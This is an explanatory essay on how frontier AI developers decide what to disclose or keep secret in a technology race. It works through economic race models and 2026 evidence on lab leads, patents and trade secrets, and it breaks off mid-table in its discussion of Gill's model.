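# How closeness to a breakthrough changes what frontier AI developers disclose

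## What can a firm in a technology race disclose, and why would it?

Companies that develop new technology constantly decide which findings to publish and which to keep secret. The choice matters most in a race, where several firms pursue the same result and the first to reach it gains the most. Drug companies race to patent a molecule. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022), an economic theory paper, gives the example of carmakers racing to mass-produce a self-driving car. In a winner-take-all race, the first firm to finish gets all or nearly all of the reward, and the runner-up gets very little for the money it spent. Other races leave room for a second and third seller.

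Companies in a race often know little about their rivals' progress. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* models a situation in which a company cannot observe its competitor's breakthrough and may fall behind without noticing. What the company learns depends a good deal on what the competitor chooses to reveal. In artificial intelligence, that choice is made by frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

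Most technology races take more than one step. Along the way, a firm makes interim breakthroughs, which bring it closer to the final result. Suppose that a laboratory called Alder finds a way to train a model with a tenth of the usual computing. Alder has not won the race, but its later experiments will need less computing, while its rival, Birch, still needs the usual amount. If Alder publishes the method, Birch can use it too, which economists call a spillover. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) reports that earlier work on such races generally concluded that an interim breakthrough benefits both the inventor and its opponent, because the technique spills over once the inventor discloses it. However, Alder may prefer to keep its method secret.

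### Four things a firm can disclose

Alder could announce that it has trained a model for a tenth of the cost without revealing how. Birch would then learn that the problem has a solution, which is valuable to any firm deciding whether to spend a year looking for one. *Dynamic R&D Competition* describes a two-stage race, modelled by the economist Choi, in which one firm's early success always helps the other because it is a sign that the first stage is not very difficult. Even a rumour can prompt a rival to start work. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, recounts from OpenAI's own report that the company started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing talk of a breakthrough elsewhere.

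Alder could also disclose how far it has got, for instance by publishing a chart of its training costs falling each month towards a target. Birch could then gauge Alder's pace and the time left without learning its methods. Real firms also share results while withholding details that could help competitors. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic during part of 2026. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Its stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

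Such redactions protect the method itself. If Alder fully described its cheap training procedure, Birch would know that the procedure works and wouldn't have to search for it, so disclosing the method creates the largest spillover. Alder can also publish part of the method, describing the idea but leaving out the settings that make it work.

A firm can also disclose dangers it finds. If Alder discovers that its cheaply trained model is alarmingly good at breaking into computer systems, it can warn others without saying anything about training. Ding argues that the warning would still harm Alder's position, because dangerous findings turn up more often in advanced projects, and a competitor who reads the warning will infer that Alder has made some progress. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used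 software. OpenAI's chief executive called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing".

That April announcement also shows how a firm can mix these kinds of disclosure. According to Ding, it paired the warning with summaries of the model's test scores, while the details of unrepaired flaws went through a separate, coordinated process. Anthropic therefore disclosed a danger and its own progress but kept the exploitable details from the public. Whether a firm "disclosed its breakthrough" thus depends on which kind of information is meant.

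### Motives for speaking and for silence

Alder has these reasons to speak:

- Its researchers want credit, which usually goes to whoever publishes first.
- A striking result attracts recruits, some of whom will only work where they can publish.
- Investors are readier to pay for the next round of training when they can see what the last one achieved.
- Customers want evidence that a product works before they build a business on it.
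- The news may convince Birch that it cannot win and make it slow down or quit, an effect that goes by the name of deterrence.
- Once the method is on the public record nobody else can patent it, and a firm that publishes for this purpose is engaging in defensive publication.
- If the method has created a danger, outsiders such as the makers of vulnerable software can help only after they hear of it.

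And these are its reasons to stay silent:

- Birch could copy the method and save itself the work, which is the spillover again.
- Even bare news of the result may alert Birch and make it speed up, the opposite of deterrence, for which the word is pursuit.
- Regulators may answer evidence of a powerful or hazardous system with new rules or delays.
- A frank account of what a model did wrong makes for bad publicity.
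- Criminals or hostile governments may put the method, or the description of the danger, to use.

It is hard to know from outside how much each of these considerations matters inside the companies, but some researchers have guessed. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from frontier developers, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. They asked whether a company would release a model that could speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected the company to keep it internal and a fifth expected a public release. Preserving a competitive advantage came up as a reason to withhold it in 12 interviews, and concerns about security or the spread of capabilities in 6. Ten interviewees mentioned financial pressure to release, including a startup founder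 who said the laboratories "need to raise another $20 billion every year".

Releasing a model is different from publishing a finding, because a firm may keep a model internal for reasons unrelated to secrecy. One of the most common reasons Field and colleagues recorded, in 10 interviews, was that computers serving customers cannot run research at the same time. The sample is small and self-selected, since 157 of the 182 people the interviewers approached did not take part. Still, competitive advantage and the need for money came up far more often than fear of misuse.

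### What would count as a breakthrough?

Frontier AI has no equivalent of the patent office that can say when a drug race has ended, and at least three different events could count as the breakthrough developers are racing towards.

One is a large gain in training efficiency, like Alder's. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of published recipes and public data collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data cut the computing needed for a given performance by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Alder's tenfold saving would therefore match most of the six-year gain from data in one discovery. Patel and Han could test only public techniques, at small scale, and the firms' private ones may be better. According to the Chinese news site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*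 (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He also credited much recent progress to algorithms.

The size of such a gain can depend on who uses the method. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. If Alder's method is one of these, a small follower who reads the full description may gain little, while Birch, which has as much computing power as Alder, gets nearly the full benefit.

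A second candidate is AI that does most AI research. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs and develops its own successor without human help. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic writes, "We are not there yet." In May 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. People are still better at choosing what to work on. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour and asked Claude to choose the next step instead. Its best model beat the human choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model of the previous November. Because Anthropic picked moments when the human had gone wrong, these figures show that the models are improving, not that they match researchers.

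The third is a commercial lead so large that competitors cannot win the customers back. It is the vaguest of them, because revenue can rise for years without anyone being able to say when the lead became decisive.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think that a race needs a clearly defined goal state, and note that there is no such thing as a GDP race. They discuss competition between states over artificial general intelligence, AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. They identify the goal as a decisive strategic advantage, a technological superiority great enough for world domination, but doubt that any single level of capability would confer it. A state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but have no such power over one at level 29. If this is right, the goal is a large enough lead over rivals rather than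 a fixed level of capability.

### Is frontier AI winner-take-all?

Most discussion of an AI race assumes that the first developer to reach a breakthrough will gain nearly all the rewards. The best argument for this assumption is based on automated research. A developer with better AI does research faster, which gives it better AI, so its lead compounds. Suppose Alder starts three months ahead of Birch and improves twice as fast. After a year, Birch would need another fifteen months to reach the level Alder has already reached.

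METR estimated that the rate of progress at Anthropic was roughly twice the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises these findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

But the arithmetic works only if the leader speeds up more than the follower does. If Birch's research also doubles in pace, Alder's advantage in capability stays the same and Birch closes it in half the time. METR studied one company, so its findings cannot settle whether leaders speed up more than followers. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised the point in a November 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests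 into one score, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the arrival of models that reason at length before they answer. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Each firm sped up once, and the lead passed from OpenAI to Anthropic. On this reading, Anthropic may simply have been late to adopt the training technique that had earlier put OpenAI in front. If so, the data show Anthropic catching up, rather than the lead that reinforces itself that others see in them.

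The standings in autumn 2026 look crowded too. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the same index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and another Anthropic model tied slightly below. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the index, calculates that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December. The gap varies by skill, and in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that it is six to seven months for cybersecurity.

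Followers can keep up cheaply. They can train their own model on the answers of a rival's model, a technique called distillation, or steal the rival's model outright. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the leading companies will soon be secure against a determined state. Buyers may also settle for a product that isn't the best. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that by August 2026 open models could do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue, and that investors had begun to fear AI models would become a commodity.

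All these comparisons are limited because they measure released models. A developer may also have hidden capability, which exists inside the company but which outsiders cannot yet observe. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026) charted Anthropic's progress, and the Chinese outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), picked out three unreleased models at the end of the curve. The latest, from November, scored well above the strongest model that Anthropic had on sale. The true gap between leader and follower is therefore probably wider than the public one. Even so, the evidence of 2026 fits a close contest in which several developers can profit better than it fits a winner-take-all race. The argument from compounding is a forecast, and a developer that believes this forecast will guard its methods whether or not it comes true.

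### Close to the finish, or ahead of the rival

Closeness to a breakthrough, which is easily confused with being in the lead, is how few steps a firm has left to the final result. A firm's lead is how many fewer steps it has left than its rival. If Alder needs two more steps and Birch needs three, Alder leads by one step. If they need ten and eleven, Alder still leads by one step, but neither firm is close. If both need one, both are as close as possible and neither leads.

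The number of steps left affects how much a published method helps Birch. With one step left, it could let Birch win the prize, whereas with ten left it saves Birch some time in a long contest. Alder's lead affects how Birch responds to news of Alder's progress. Ding distinguishes a contestable lead, small enough that the rival can still overtake by working harder, from an insurmountable one. The news gives Birch a reason to speed up if the lead is contestable and a reason to give up if it is insurmountable.

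Outsiders can estimate a lead, as Raschka's figure of 93 days shows. Closeness is harder to estimate because people disagree about where the finish is. Even Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research has not settled the question. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Anthropic, which has far more data, says that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for, but that it is not inevitable.

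## Why does secrecy pay more as the finish nears?

Suppose Alder and Birch work at the same pace, so each is equally likely to complete the next step. The race is then like a series of fair coin tosses, where heads moves Alder forward and tails moves Birch. If Alder needs *a* more steps and Birch needs *b*, one of them will have finished by toss *a* + *b* − 1, and Alder wins if at least *a* of those tosses are heads.

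When Alder leads Birch by one step, it wins 58.8% of the time with 10 steps left to Birch's 11, 63.7% with 4 left to Birch's 5, and 75% with 1 left to Birch's 2. If Alder publishes the method behind its latest step and Birch can use it immediately, the firms are level again and Alder's chance of winning drops to 50%. Publishing therefore lowers Alder's chance by 8.8 percentage points with 10 steps left, 13.7 with 4 left, and 25 with 1 left.

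Giving Birch a step reduces Alder's chance of winning more near the finish, because a single step decides only close races. It changes the winner only if both firms would otherwise have reached a point where each needed one more step, and Alder would then have finished first. When the firms need 10 and 11 more steps, 17.6% of races reach that point. When they need 1 and 2, half do. In a long race, luck usually puts one firm or the other more than one step ahead.

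Suppose the prize is worth 100 and publishing brings Alder a fixed benefit of 12 in recruits, credit and investment. With ten steps left, Alder would lose 8.8 by publishing, so it publishes. With four steps left, or one, it would lose more than 12, so it hides the method. Alder switches between six steps, where the loss is 11.3, and five, where it is 12.3, even though its character and its view of openness have not changed.

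The size of the lead can reverse this pattern. The table gives the percentage points that Alder loses by handing Birch one step.

| Steps Alder has left | Alder leads by one step | Alder leads by five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 13.7 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 25.0 | 1.6 |

When Alder has 1 step left and Birch has 6, Alder wins 98.4% of the time if it stays silent and 96.9% if it publishes. Publishing lowers Alder's chances only slightly because Birch has almost no time to use what it learns. Secrecy helps most when the finish is near and the rival could still catch up.

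Among other simplifications, the example holds the benefit of publishing fixed. That benefit may grow near the finish, since investors would presumably pay more for news of the second-to-last step than for news of the first. Birch also never reacts to what it hears, so the example excludes both attempts to catch up and the deterrence that Gill models in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*.

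### A rival that changes its plans

*Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models a rival that can react. Two firms race to develop a product, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. Each can start developing with an old technology or look for a new one that would make development faster. In the paper's example, the Covid-19 vaccine, Oxford-AstraZeneca and Janssen used viral vectors, an established technology, while Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech worked with messenger RNA, which nobody had yet put to practical use. In the model, each firm knows what it has found but cannot see what its rival has found or is working on.

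Success comes at random, at a constant yearly rate: λL for developing the product with the old technology, μ for finding the new technology, and λH for developing the product with the new one. In this example, λL is 0.2, μ is 0.4 and λH is 1, and each firm spends 1 a year for as long as the race lasts. Developing the product then takes five years on average with the old technology, while the new one takes an average of two and a half years to find and another year to use.

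A firm that finds the new technology can either patent it and offer its rival a licence for a take-it-or-leave-it fee, or develop the product in secret. Secrecy is risky because the rival may later find the same technology and patent it. The prior-use defence may still protect the firm by letting it keep using a technology it found before its rival patented it. Kim and Poggi write β for the probability that this defence succeeds.

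Suppose that Alder has just found the new technology and Birch has not. Their formulas give Alder these expected profits:

| Prize | Chance that the prior-use defence succeeds | Alder patents and licenses | Alder hides its discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100% | 12.3 | 12.0 |
| 100 | 100% | 83.2 | 84.9 |
| 100 | 0% | 83.2 | 75.2 |

Alder discloses its discovery when the prize is 15, but hides it when the prize is 100 and the defence is sure. It hides because of how Birch would respond to the news. Once Birch learns that Alder has the faster technology, it knows that time is short, so it stops searching and gambles on the old technology. With a prize of 100, that gamble is worth 15.8 to Birch. If Birch hears nothing, it keeps searching for what Alder already has, and its prospects are worth only 13.4. Birch will refuse any licence that leaves it worse off than the gamble, so Alder gives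 up the difference, 2.4, by announcing its discovery.

When the prize is very large, Alder would earn too little from a licence to justify revealing its discovery. One firm wins the prize either way, so sharing the technology only ends the race sooner, which saves the two firms about 0.7 in combined research costs. That saving is the same for any prize, but the value to Birch of learning about the discovery grows with the prize. At a moderate prize of 15, the news is worth 0.4 to Birch, less than the saving, so Alder licenses. At very large prizes the news is worth more than the saving, and Alder hides its discovery even though the model lets it dictate the licence fee.

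Kim and Poggi state the condition exactly. Let l be the licence fee and V the profit each firm would expect, before any fee, if both used the new technology. A firm whose rival is still searching, and would itself patent a discovery, patents if

l / V > λH / (λH + μ(2 − β)).

A larger prize lowers the left side, because the part of the fee that comes from saved costs does not grow with the prize. A stronger prior-use defence raises the right side. In the example where the defence always succeeds, Alder switches from licensing to secrecy at a prize of 29. If the defence fails at least a quarter of the time, Alder licenses however large the prize is, because Birch might otherwise patent the technology and charge Alder for using it. For some combinations of prize and defence, firms in the model patent some discoveries and hide others.

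Unlike the coin tosses, which compare different points in one race, the model compares races with different prizes. But its formula also depends on how long each stage takes. If every stage took half as long, firms would switch from licensing to hiding at a prize of 14.5 instead of 29, so a firm racing for a prize of 15 would now hide its work. A nearer finish has a similar effect to a bigger prize, because firms have less research spending left to save by sharing.

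Alder hid its method in the coin-toss example, but in Kim and Poggi's model a patent would protect the method, and the firm hides the fact that it has succeeded. When Kim and Poggi let each firm see the other's discoveries, the first to find the new technology always patents and licenses it. Concealment also has no benefit if Birch would keep searching whatever it heard, which happens when the new technology is quick enough to find.

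Concealment can waste a rival's time on finding what already exists. But *Protecting intermediate innovations when ideas are scarce* identifies a case where society does better with secrecy. If the final product is expensive to develop and the idea it needs is common, patenting the intermediate result can draw firms into duplicating each other's work.

### Waiting for a better invention

Patents can also delay disclosure even when nobody is trying to mislead a rival. *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2016) models a firm that makes a breakthrough nobody else can see and then improves it in private. The breakthrough's value rises quickly at first and more slowly later. Filing a patent ends the race, wins the reward and discloses the technology. The firm waits until the value added by further work just offsets the research cost, the interest lost by delaying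 the reward, and the risk that a rival files first.

Suppose Alder can file a patent now on an invention worth 100, or spend 20 on another year's work and raise its value to 140. There is a 10% chance that Birch files during that year and leaves Alder with nothing. If the law lets an inventor keep half of an invention's value, filing now brings 50 and waiting brings an average of 43 after subtracting the 20. If the inventor keeps all of it, filing now brings 100 and waiting brings 106. Stronger patent protection leads Alder to wait because Alder keeps more of the improvement that the 20 pays for.

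Hopenhayn and Squintani show that stronger patents can either delay or speed up the disclosure of inventions, though economists had usually presumed that they speed it up. Stronger patents delay disclosure when they add more to the gain from further improvement than to the cost of putting off the reward, and otherwise they speed it up.

A company has less reason to wait when a rival may soon file first. If Birch has a 25% chance of filing within the year, Alder should file now under either law. Hopenhayn and Squintani call this the fear of pre-emption, and their best-known example is the telephone. Alexander Graham Bell knew that competitors were filing applications, so he rushed to file his own before he had finished the invention. Elisha Gray filed a preliminary notice on the same day. When Hopenhayn and Squintani fitted an extended model to American seed breeding in the late 1980s, they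 found that companies filed too soon, and that the best research time for society was 43% longer than the time companies took.

On this account, a firm becomes more willing to disclose as its invention matures, because it has less to gain by waiting. Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, in *Researchers' Dilemma*, study the same choice among researchers who let an idea mature before publishing it to establish priority. The coin-toss example gives the opposite result because Alder's published method only moved Birch a step closer to the prize, whereas Bell's filing claimed the prize for Bell.

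A frontier developer is usually in Alder's position. A paper on a cheaper way to train models may win its authors credit, but not the market for AI or the benefits of automated research. Fear of pre-emption can therefore make a developer rush to claim credit for a result, but it gives the developer no reason to release the details.

### A date after which firms stop publishing

In *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, Yangbo Song and Mofei Zhao prove that a firm in their model publishes an interim breakthrough if it comes before a certain date and hides it if it comes later. If the firm has found nothing by a still later date, it quits. The result also appears in the 2021 journal version. Choi's earlier model could not have produced it, because no firm in that model can hide a success.

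In Song and Zhao's model, two firms race through two stages, without knowing whether the first can be solved. Both grow more pessimistic as time passes without a solution. A firm that publishes a first-stage solution collects an interim reward, or half of it if the rival has also found a solution. Publishing also lets the rival start the second stage immediately. Whoever finishes the second stage first wins the final prize.

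In their numerical example, the interim reward is 1, the final prize is 0.2, and the first stage has an 80% chance of being solvable. One unit of time is the average time a solvable first stage takes. Firms publish a success that comes before time 0.103, hide one that comes between 0.103 and 0.294, and quit at 0.294 if they have found nothing. When research costs a quarter as much, firms persist longer and the two cutoffs move to 1.346 and 1.537. The window in which firms hide a success lasts about 0.19 units in both cases.

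Suppose Alder solves the first stage just before the quitting date and Birch is still stuck. If Alder publishes, it collects the interim reward and has an even chance of the final prize, for an expected total of 1.1. If it keeps quiet, Birch will probably give up and Alder will collect both rewards, worth 1.2. Earlier in the race, silence is riskier because Birch has time to solve the first stage and claim half of the interim reward.

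In this theorem, the incentive for secrecy changes over time because the rival gets closer to giving up. The theorem doesn't show that firms become more secretive as they approach the finish, since a firm that has solved the first stage has one stage left whether it solved it early or late. If Birch didn't intend to quit, Alder would have no quitting date to wait for.

That assumption fits whole frontier AI companies badly. Several developers were close together in autumn 2026, and none could easily have left the race unnoticed, which the model requires them to be able to do. The assumption fits a single line of research better. A laboratory can drop a training technique after months of failure without telling anyone, so a competitor that has made the technique work would have reason to keep quiet until the laboratory gives up. Research of this kind also realistically involves uncertainty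 about whether a technique can work at all, which Kim and Poggi leave out of their model.

For firms to publish early, the interim reward times the success rate in the first stage must also exceed the final prize times the success rate in the second. In Song and Zhao's example, this condition fails if the final prize is more than twice the interim reward. A developer that expects the winner of the AI race to take nearly everything must think the final prize is worth many times more than the credit for one technique, so it has reason to keep its work secret from the start.

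The assumption of complete spillover is also doubtful, because a developer can withhold part of a method and a small rival may lack the computing power to use it. Publishing early would then hurt a developer less than it does in the model, so a real developer might stay open for longer.

### Patents that rarely protect a training method

Licensing in Kim and Poggi's model requires an enforceable patent, which is hard to get for AI under American law. In April 2025 a federal appeals court ruled in Recentive v. Fox that a company cannot patent the use of generic machine learning in a new setting without claiming a specific improvement to the technique, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp* (2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that December, according to IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive’s Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine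 Learning Claims* (2025).

A real improvement in training has a better chance of being patented. In September 2025 a review panel at the US patent office held that claims to a training method were eligible for patenting because they improved the technology itself. The office made the ruling a precedent two months later, in USPTO's *PTAB designates as precedential an Appeals Review Panel decision* (2025). But the panel left in place a separate rejection of the claims as obvious. DeepMind's application had an earliest priority date of July 2016, according to Mondaq's *Ex Parte Desjardins Bolsters Patent Eligibility for AI Related Inventions*, so after nine years the company had established only that its method was the kind of thing a patent can cover.

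A granted patent may still be hard to enforce. Before suing, the owner needs a reasonable basis for believing that a competitor uses the patented method, and Mayer Brown's *Developing an IP Strategy for Protecting AI Assets and Outputs* notes that this is difficult to establish when nobody can see how the competitor's model works. Developers still file patents. PatentVest, a patent-analysis company, counts 69 families of related patents at OpenAI, 49 of which OpenAI filed itself, but finds that they closely follow OpenAI's products.

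Weak patents favour secrecy in two ways. Alder cannot charge Birch for a method that it cannot protect, so it loses the licence fee that rewarded disclosure. Alder also has little reason to fear that Birch will patent the same method and shut it out, which has the same effect as a prior-use defence that always succeeds. But Kim and Poggi assume, rather than prove, that a firm with an unpatentable method discloses nothing, and they leave out the credit, recruits and investment that lead AI companies to publish without a patent.

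Wright, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that trade secrets suit AI companies better than patents do. Trade secrets need no application and last as long as the secret does. They can also cover knowledge of which approaches failed, and that knowledge might save a rival months of work.

### Secrets that leave with the staff

Employees who leave an AI developer can take its trade secrets with them. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* link the growth of trade secret suits to fierce competition for engineers and the scarcity of other protection. The suits are hard to win. Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of benefiting from trade secrets allegedly taken by departing xAI employees. A judge dismissed the claims in 2026 because xAI had not alleged facts that tied OpenAI's own conduct to the alleged theft, according to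 Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. Had the case continued, xAI would have had to show that the material influenced OpenAI's models. Beck Reed Riden doubts that anyone could determine this without deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

Leaks make secrecy less valuable. In the coin-toss example, if there is an even chance that Birch will immediately learn Alder's latest method from a new employee, whatever Alder decides, secrecy is worth half as much: 4.4 with ten steps left, 6.8 with four and 12.5 with one. If publishing brings a benefit of 12, Alder now publishes with four steps left, where it previously kept its method secret, and chooses secrecy only near the very end. In practice, the value of secrecy probably differs more between early and late steps than in this example, because fewer people have time to change jobs during one step than during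 ten.

Birch may also find the method without any help. The coin tosses already account for this, because Kim and Poggi's rate μ includes the steps Birch completes on its own. It becomes a reason to publish in Song and Zhao's model, where a firm that waits may have to share the interim reward. In AI, no court divides the credit between two laboratories that find the same technique. The first to publish may get nearly all of it, so the other loses more by waiting than it would in their model.

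How long a method stays exclusive is difficult to observe. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by four months in 2026, which gives a rough idea, but that gap reflects everything followers do to catch up, including distillation, rather than the spread of any one technique. If a hidden method gives Alder an advantage for about four months, the value of hiding it depends on how close the finish is. Birch will have the method for nearly the whole race if the finish is five years away, but if it is three months away, the race may be over before Birch finds it.

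## When does a firm near the finish gain by publishing?

Alder can demonstrate its cheaply trained model publicly without revealing the method. The news may then deter Birch or spur it on, depending largely on how far Birch has got.

Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, modelled two firms that must each complete two steps, can see each other's progress, and can spend more on effort to finish the next step sooner. They proved that a firm one step ahead works harder than its rival, and that both work harder still if the rival catches up, because the former leader then has more to lose and the former follower has more to win.

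How a firm responds when it first falls behind is less certain. The firm has a reason to slow down or quit, because its next step would now only bring it level with the leader, but it also has a reason to speed up if the leader does. Grossman and Shapiro simulated the race with many prizes, costs and interest rates, and no firm that fell behind sped up, although they could construct a special case in which one would.

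Harris and Vickers, in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), found that the leader tries harder than the follower and that effort rises as the gap narrows. People seem to behave similarly. Kassab and Xie paired participants at random in a laboratory patent race for *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (2025), and average effort was highest among those who were tied. A lead matters less if the rival can jump ahead in one move. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* gives examples in which a slight lead keeps a rival out of the race, and others in which the chance of leapfrogging makes competition vigorous.

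### What an announcement is worth

In the coin-toss race, Alder wins 75% of the time when it has one step left and Birch has two. If Alder's announcement discourages Birch into working at half its old pace, Alder's chance rises to 88.9%.

But Birch may also be one step from the finish without Alder knowing. The race is then even, and if the news makes Birch work 50% faster, Alder's chance of winning falls from 50% to 40%. The announcement raises Alder's chance by 13.9 percentage points if Birch is behind and lowers it by 10 if Birch is level, so it improves Alder's chance overall if the probability that Birch is behind is above about 42%.

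That figure assumes that a discouraged Birch stays slow even after it catches up, which favors Alder. If Birch instead speeds up by half once it catches up, the announcement raises Alder's chance only from 75% to 80%. Announcing then benefits Alder only if the probability that Birch is behind is above two-thirds. Even if Alder is certain that Birch is behind, a one-in-eight chance that the demonstration reveals the step Birch is missing cancels the gain.

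Discouraging Birch also helps Alder less near the end of the race. When Alder has four steps left and Birch has five, permanently halving Birch's pace would raise Alder's chance of winning from 63.7% to 91.2%, about twice the gain when Alder has one step left. But a firm with five steps left has little reason to be discouraged by a one-step gap, and might not slow down at all.

### When neither firm can see the other's progress

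These examples assume how Birch reacts. Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, derives a rival's reaction in a two-step race where each firm's progress is private. A firm can prove that it has completed the first step without revealing how. For example, a drug company can publish audited trial results without details of the drug, and Samsung released a video of a folding phone. A firm cannot prove that it has not completed that step.

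The results depend on one measure of difficulty, the cost of effort multiplied by the interest rate and divided by the prize. Kocourek first solves the race for firms that can see each other's progress. In that case, at a difficulty of 0.1, a firm with two steps left works 29% less hard if its rival has completed a step than if the rival has not, while a firm with one step left works 48% harder. At a difficulty of 0.2, the reduction is still 29%, but the increase falls to 36%.

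When progress is private, Alder must also consider that if it reveals a success, Birch will know where Alder stands, but Alder will still not know where Birch stands. In this model, a firm never reveals a success once its rival has revealed one, because the rival would learn that the two were level and would work harder.

How Alder resolves this depends on the difficulty:

- Above about 0.17, firms reveal a success at once. The rival will probably stay behind for a long time, so there is plenty of time for discouragement to work.
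- Below about 0.11, they never reveal. The rival will probably catch up soon, and from then on the news would only spur it.
- In between, a successful firm would like to discourage its rival but would rather the rival spoke first. Firms reveal some successes and keep others quiet, and after a certain date they reveal none, because the risk that the rival has also succeeded has grown too large.

Kocourek gauges how hard the research is by the share of the prize that a firm with no rival could expect at the start to earn, after paying for its research and allowing for the delay. If that share is below 26.3%, the research is hard enough for competing firms to reveal at once, and if it is above 34.8%, they never reveal.

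Because the measure of difficulty includes the prize, doubling the prize halves the measured difficulty. Firms that would announce every success at 0.2 would announce nothing at 0.1, even though the research is no easier. A developer that expects an enormous reward for winning the AI race therefore has less to gain from this kind of announcement than you would expect from the difficulty of its research alone. In Kim and Poggi's model, firms also hide more when the prize is larger, but for a different reason.

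If one firm faces a difficulty of 0.2 and the other 0.1, the firm with the easier task reveals a success immediately, up to a deadline, while the other never reveals one. A firm known to have a head start is also more willing to reveal a success.

Kocourek ranks optional, compulsory and impossible revelation by the profit that firms expect before the race begins. At every level of difficulty, firms do better when they may choose to reveal than when they must. They also do at least as well with the choice as when they cannot reveal anything. If the research has a difficulty below about 0.146, firms prefer being unable to reveal over being forced to, and above that level they prefer being forced. The differences are small, around half a percent of expected profit, and the ranking covers only the two firms. Customers who want the invention early, or bystanders whom it might harm, could rank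 the arrangements differently.

Kocourek found the model's thresholds by computer. The model has a fixed finish and leaves out leaks, investors and the possibility that rivals learn from a success that the problem can be solved. Kocourek also describes a model by Hörner in which the race never ends and the leading firm earns money for as long as it stays ahead. In that race, competition is not always fiercest when the firms are closest. If the goal in AI is a large enough lead, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think, Hörner's model may be the better comparison.

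### Why a leader might publish good results and hide the best

In Kocourek's model, firms either succeed or don't, and their announcements give rivals no useful knowledge. In Gill's model, from *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, results vary in quality and publishing them helps the rival. Alder has finished the first stage of research, and Birch has not. The quality of Alder's result is between 0 and 1, and a better result tends to lead to a more valuable product, worth at most 1. Alder decides whether to pay for development and whether to publish.

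Birch can read what Alder publishes but cannot see whether Alder is still pursuing the breakthrough. If Alder's result is better than Birch's, publishing it helps Birch catch up partway. Publishing also convinces Birch that Alder is carrying on, since a firm that planned to give up would have no reason to pay even the small cost of publishing.

Suppose development costs 0.5, each firm keeps 80% of its product's value if both finish, and publication closes half the gap in quality. Under Gill's formulas, Alder gives up if its result is below 0.18, publishes if it is between 0.18 and 0.31, and develops in secret if it is higher. If Birch knows that Alder is continuing, it needs a result of at least 0.25 to continue. If Alder is silent, Birch will continue with a result as low as 0.19, because Alder may have given up.

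If Birch's own result is 0.2, it will continue unless Alder publishes. If Alder publishes a result of 0.25, Birch can improve its own to 0.225, but that is still too low, and Birch quits. With only 0.1 against Alder's 0.8, Birch would quit if Alder stayed silent, but publication would lift Birch to 0.45 and keep it in the race. Alder's best results are dangerous to publish because Birch learns the most from them. If publication closed only a tenth of the gap between their results, Alder would publish every result good enough to develop.

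This is one of four cases in Gill's model:

| Development cost | Competition between finished products | What the leader does |
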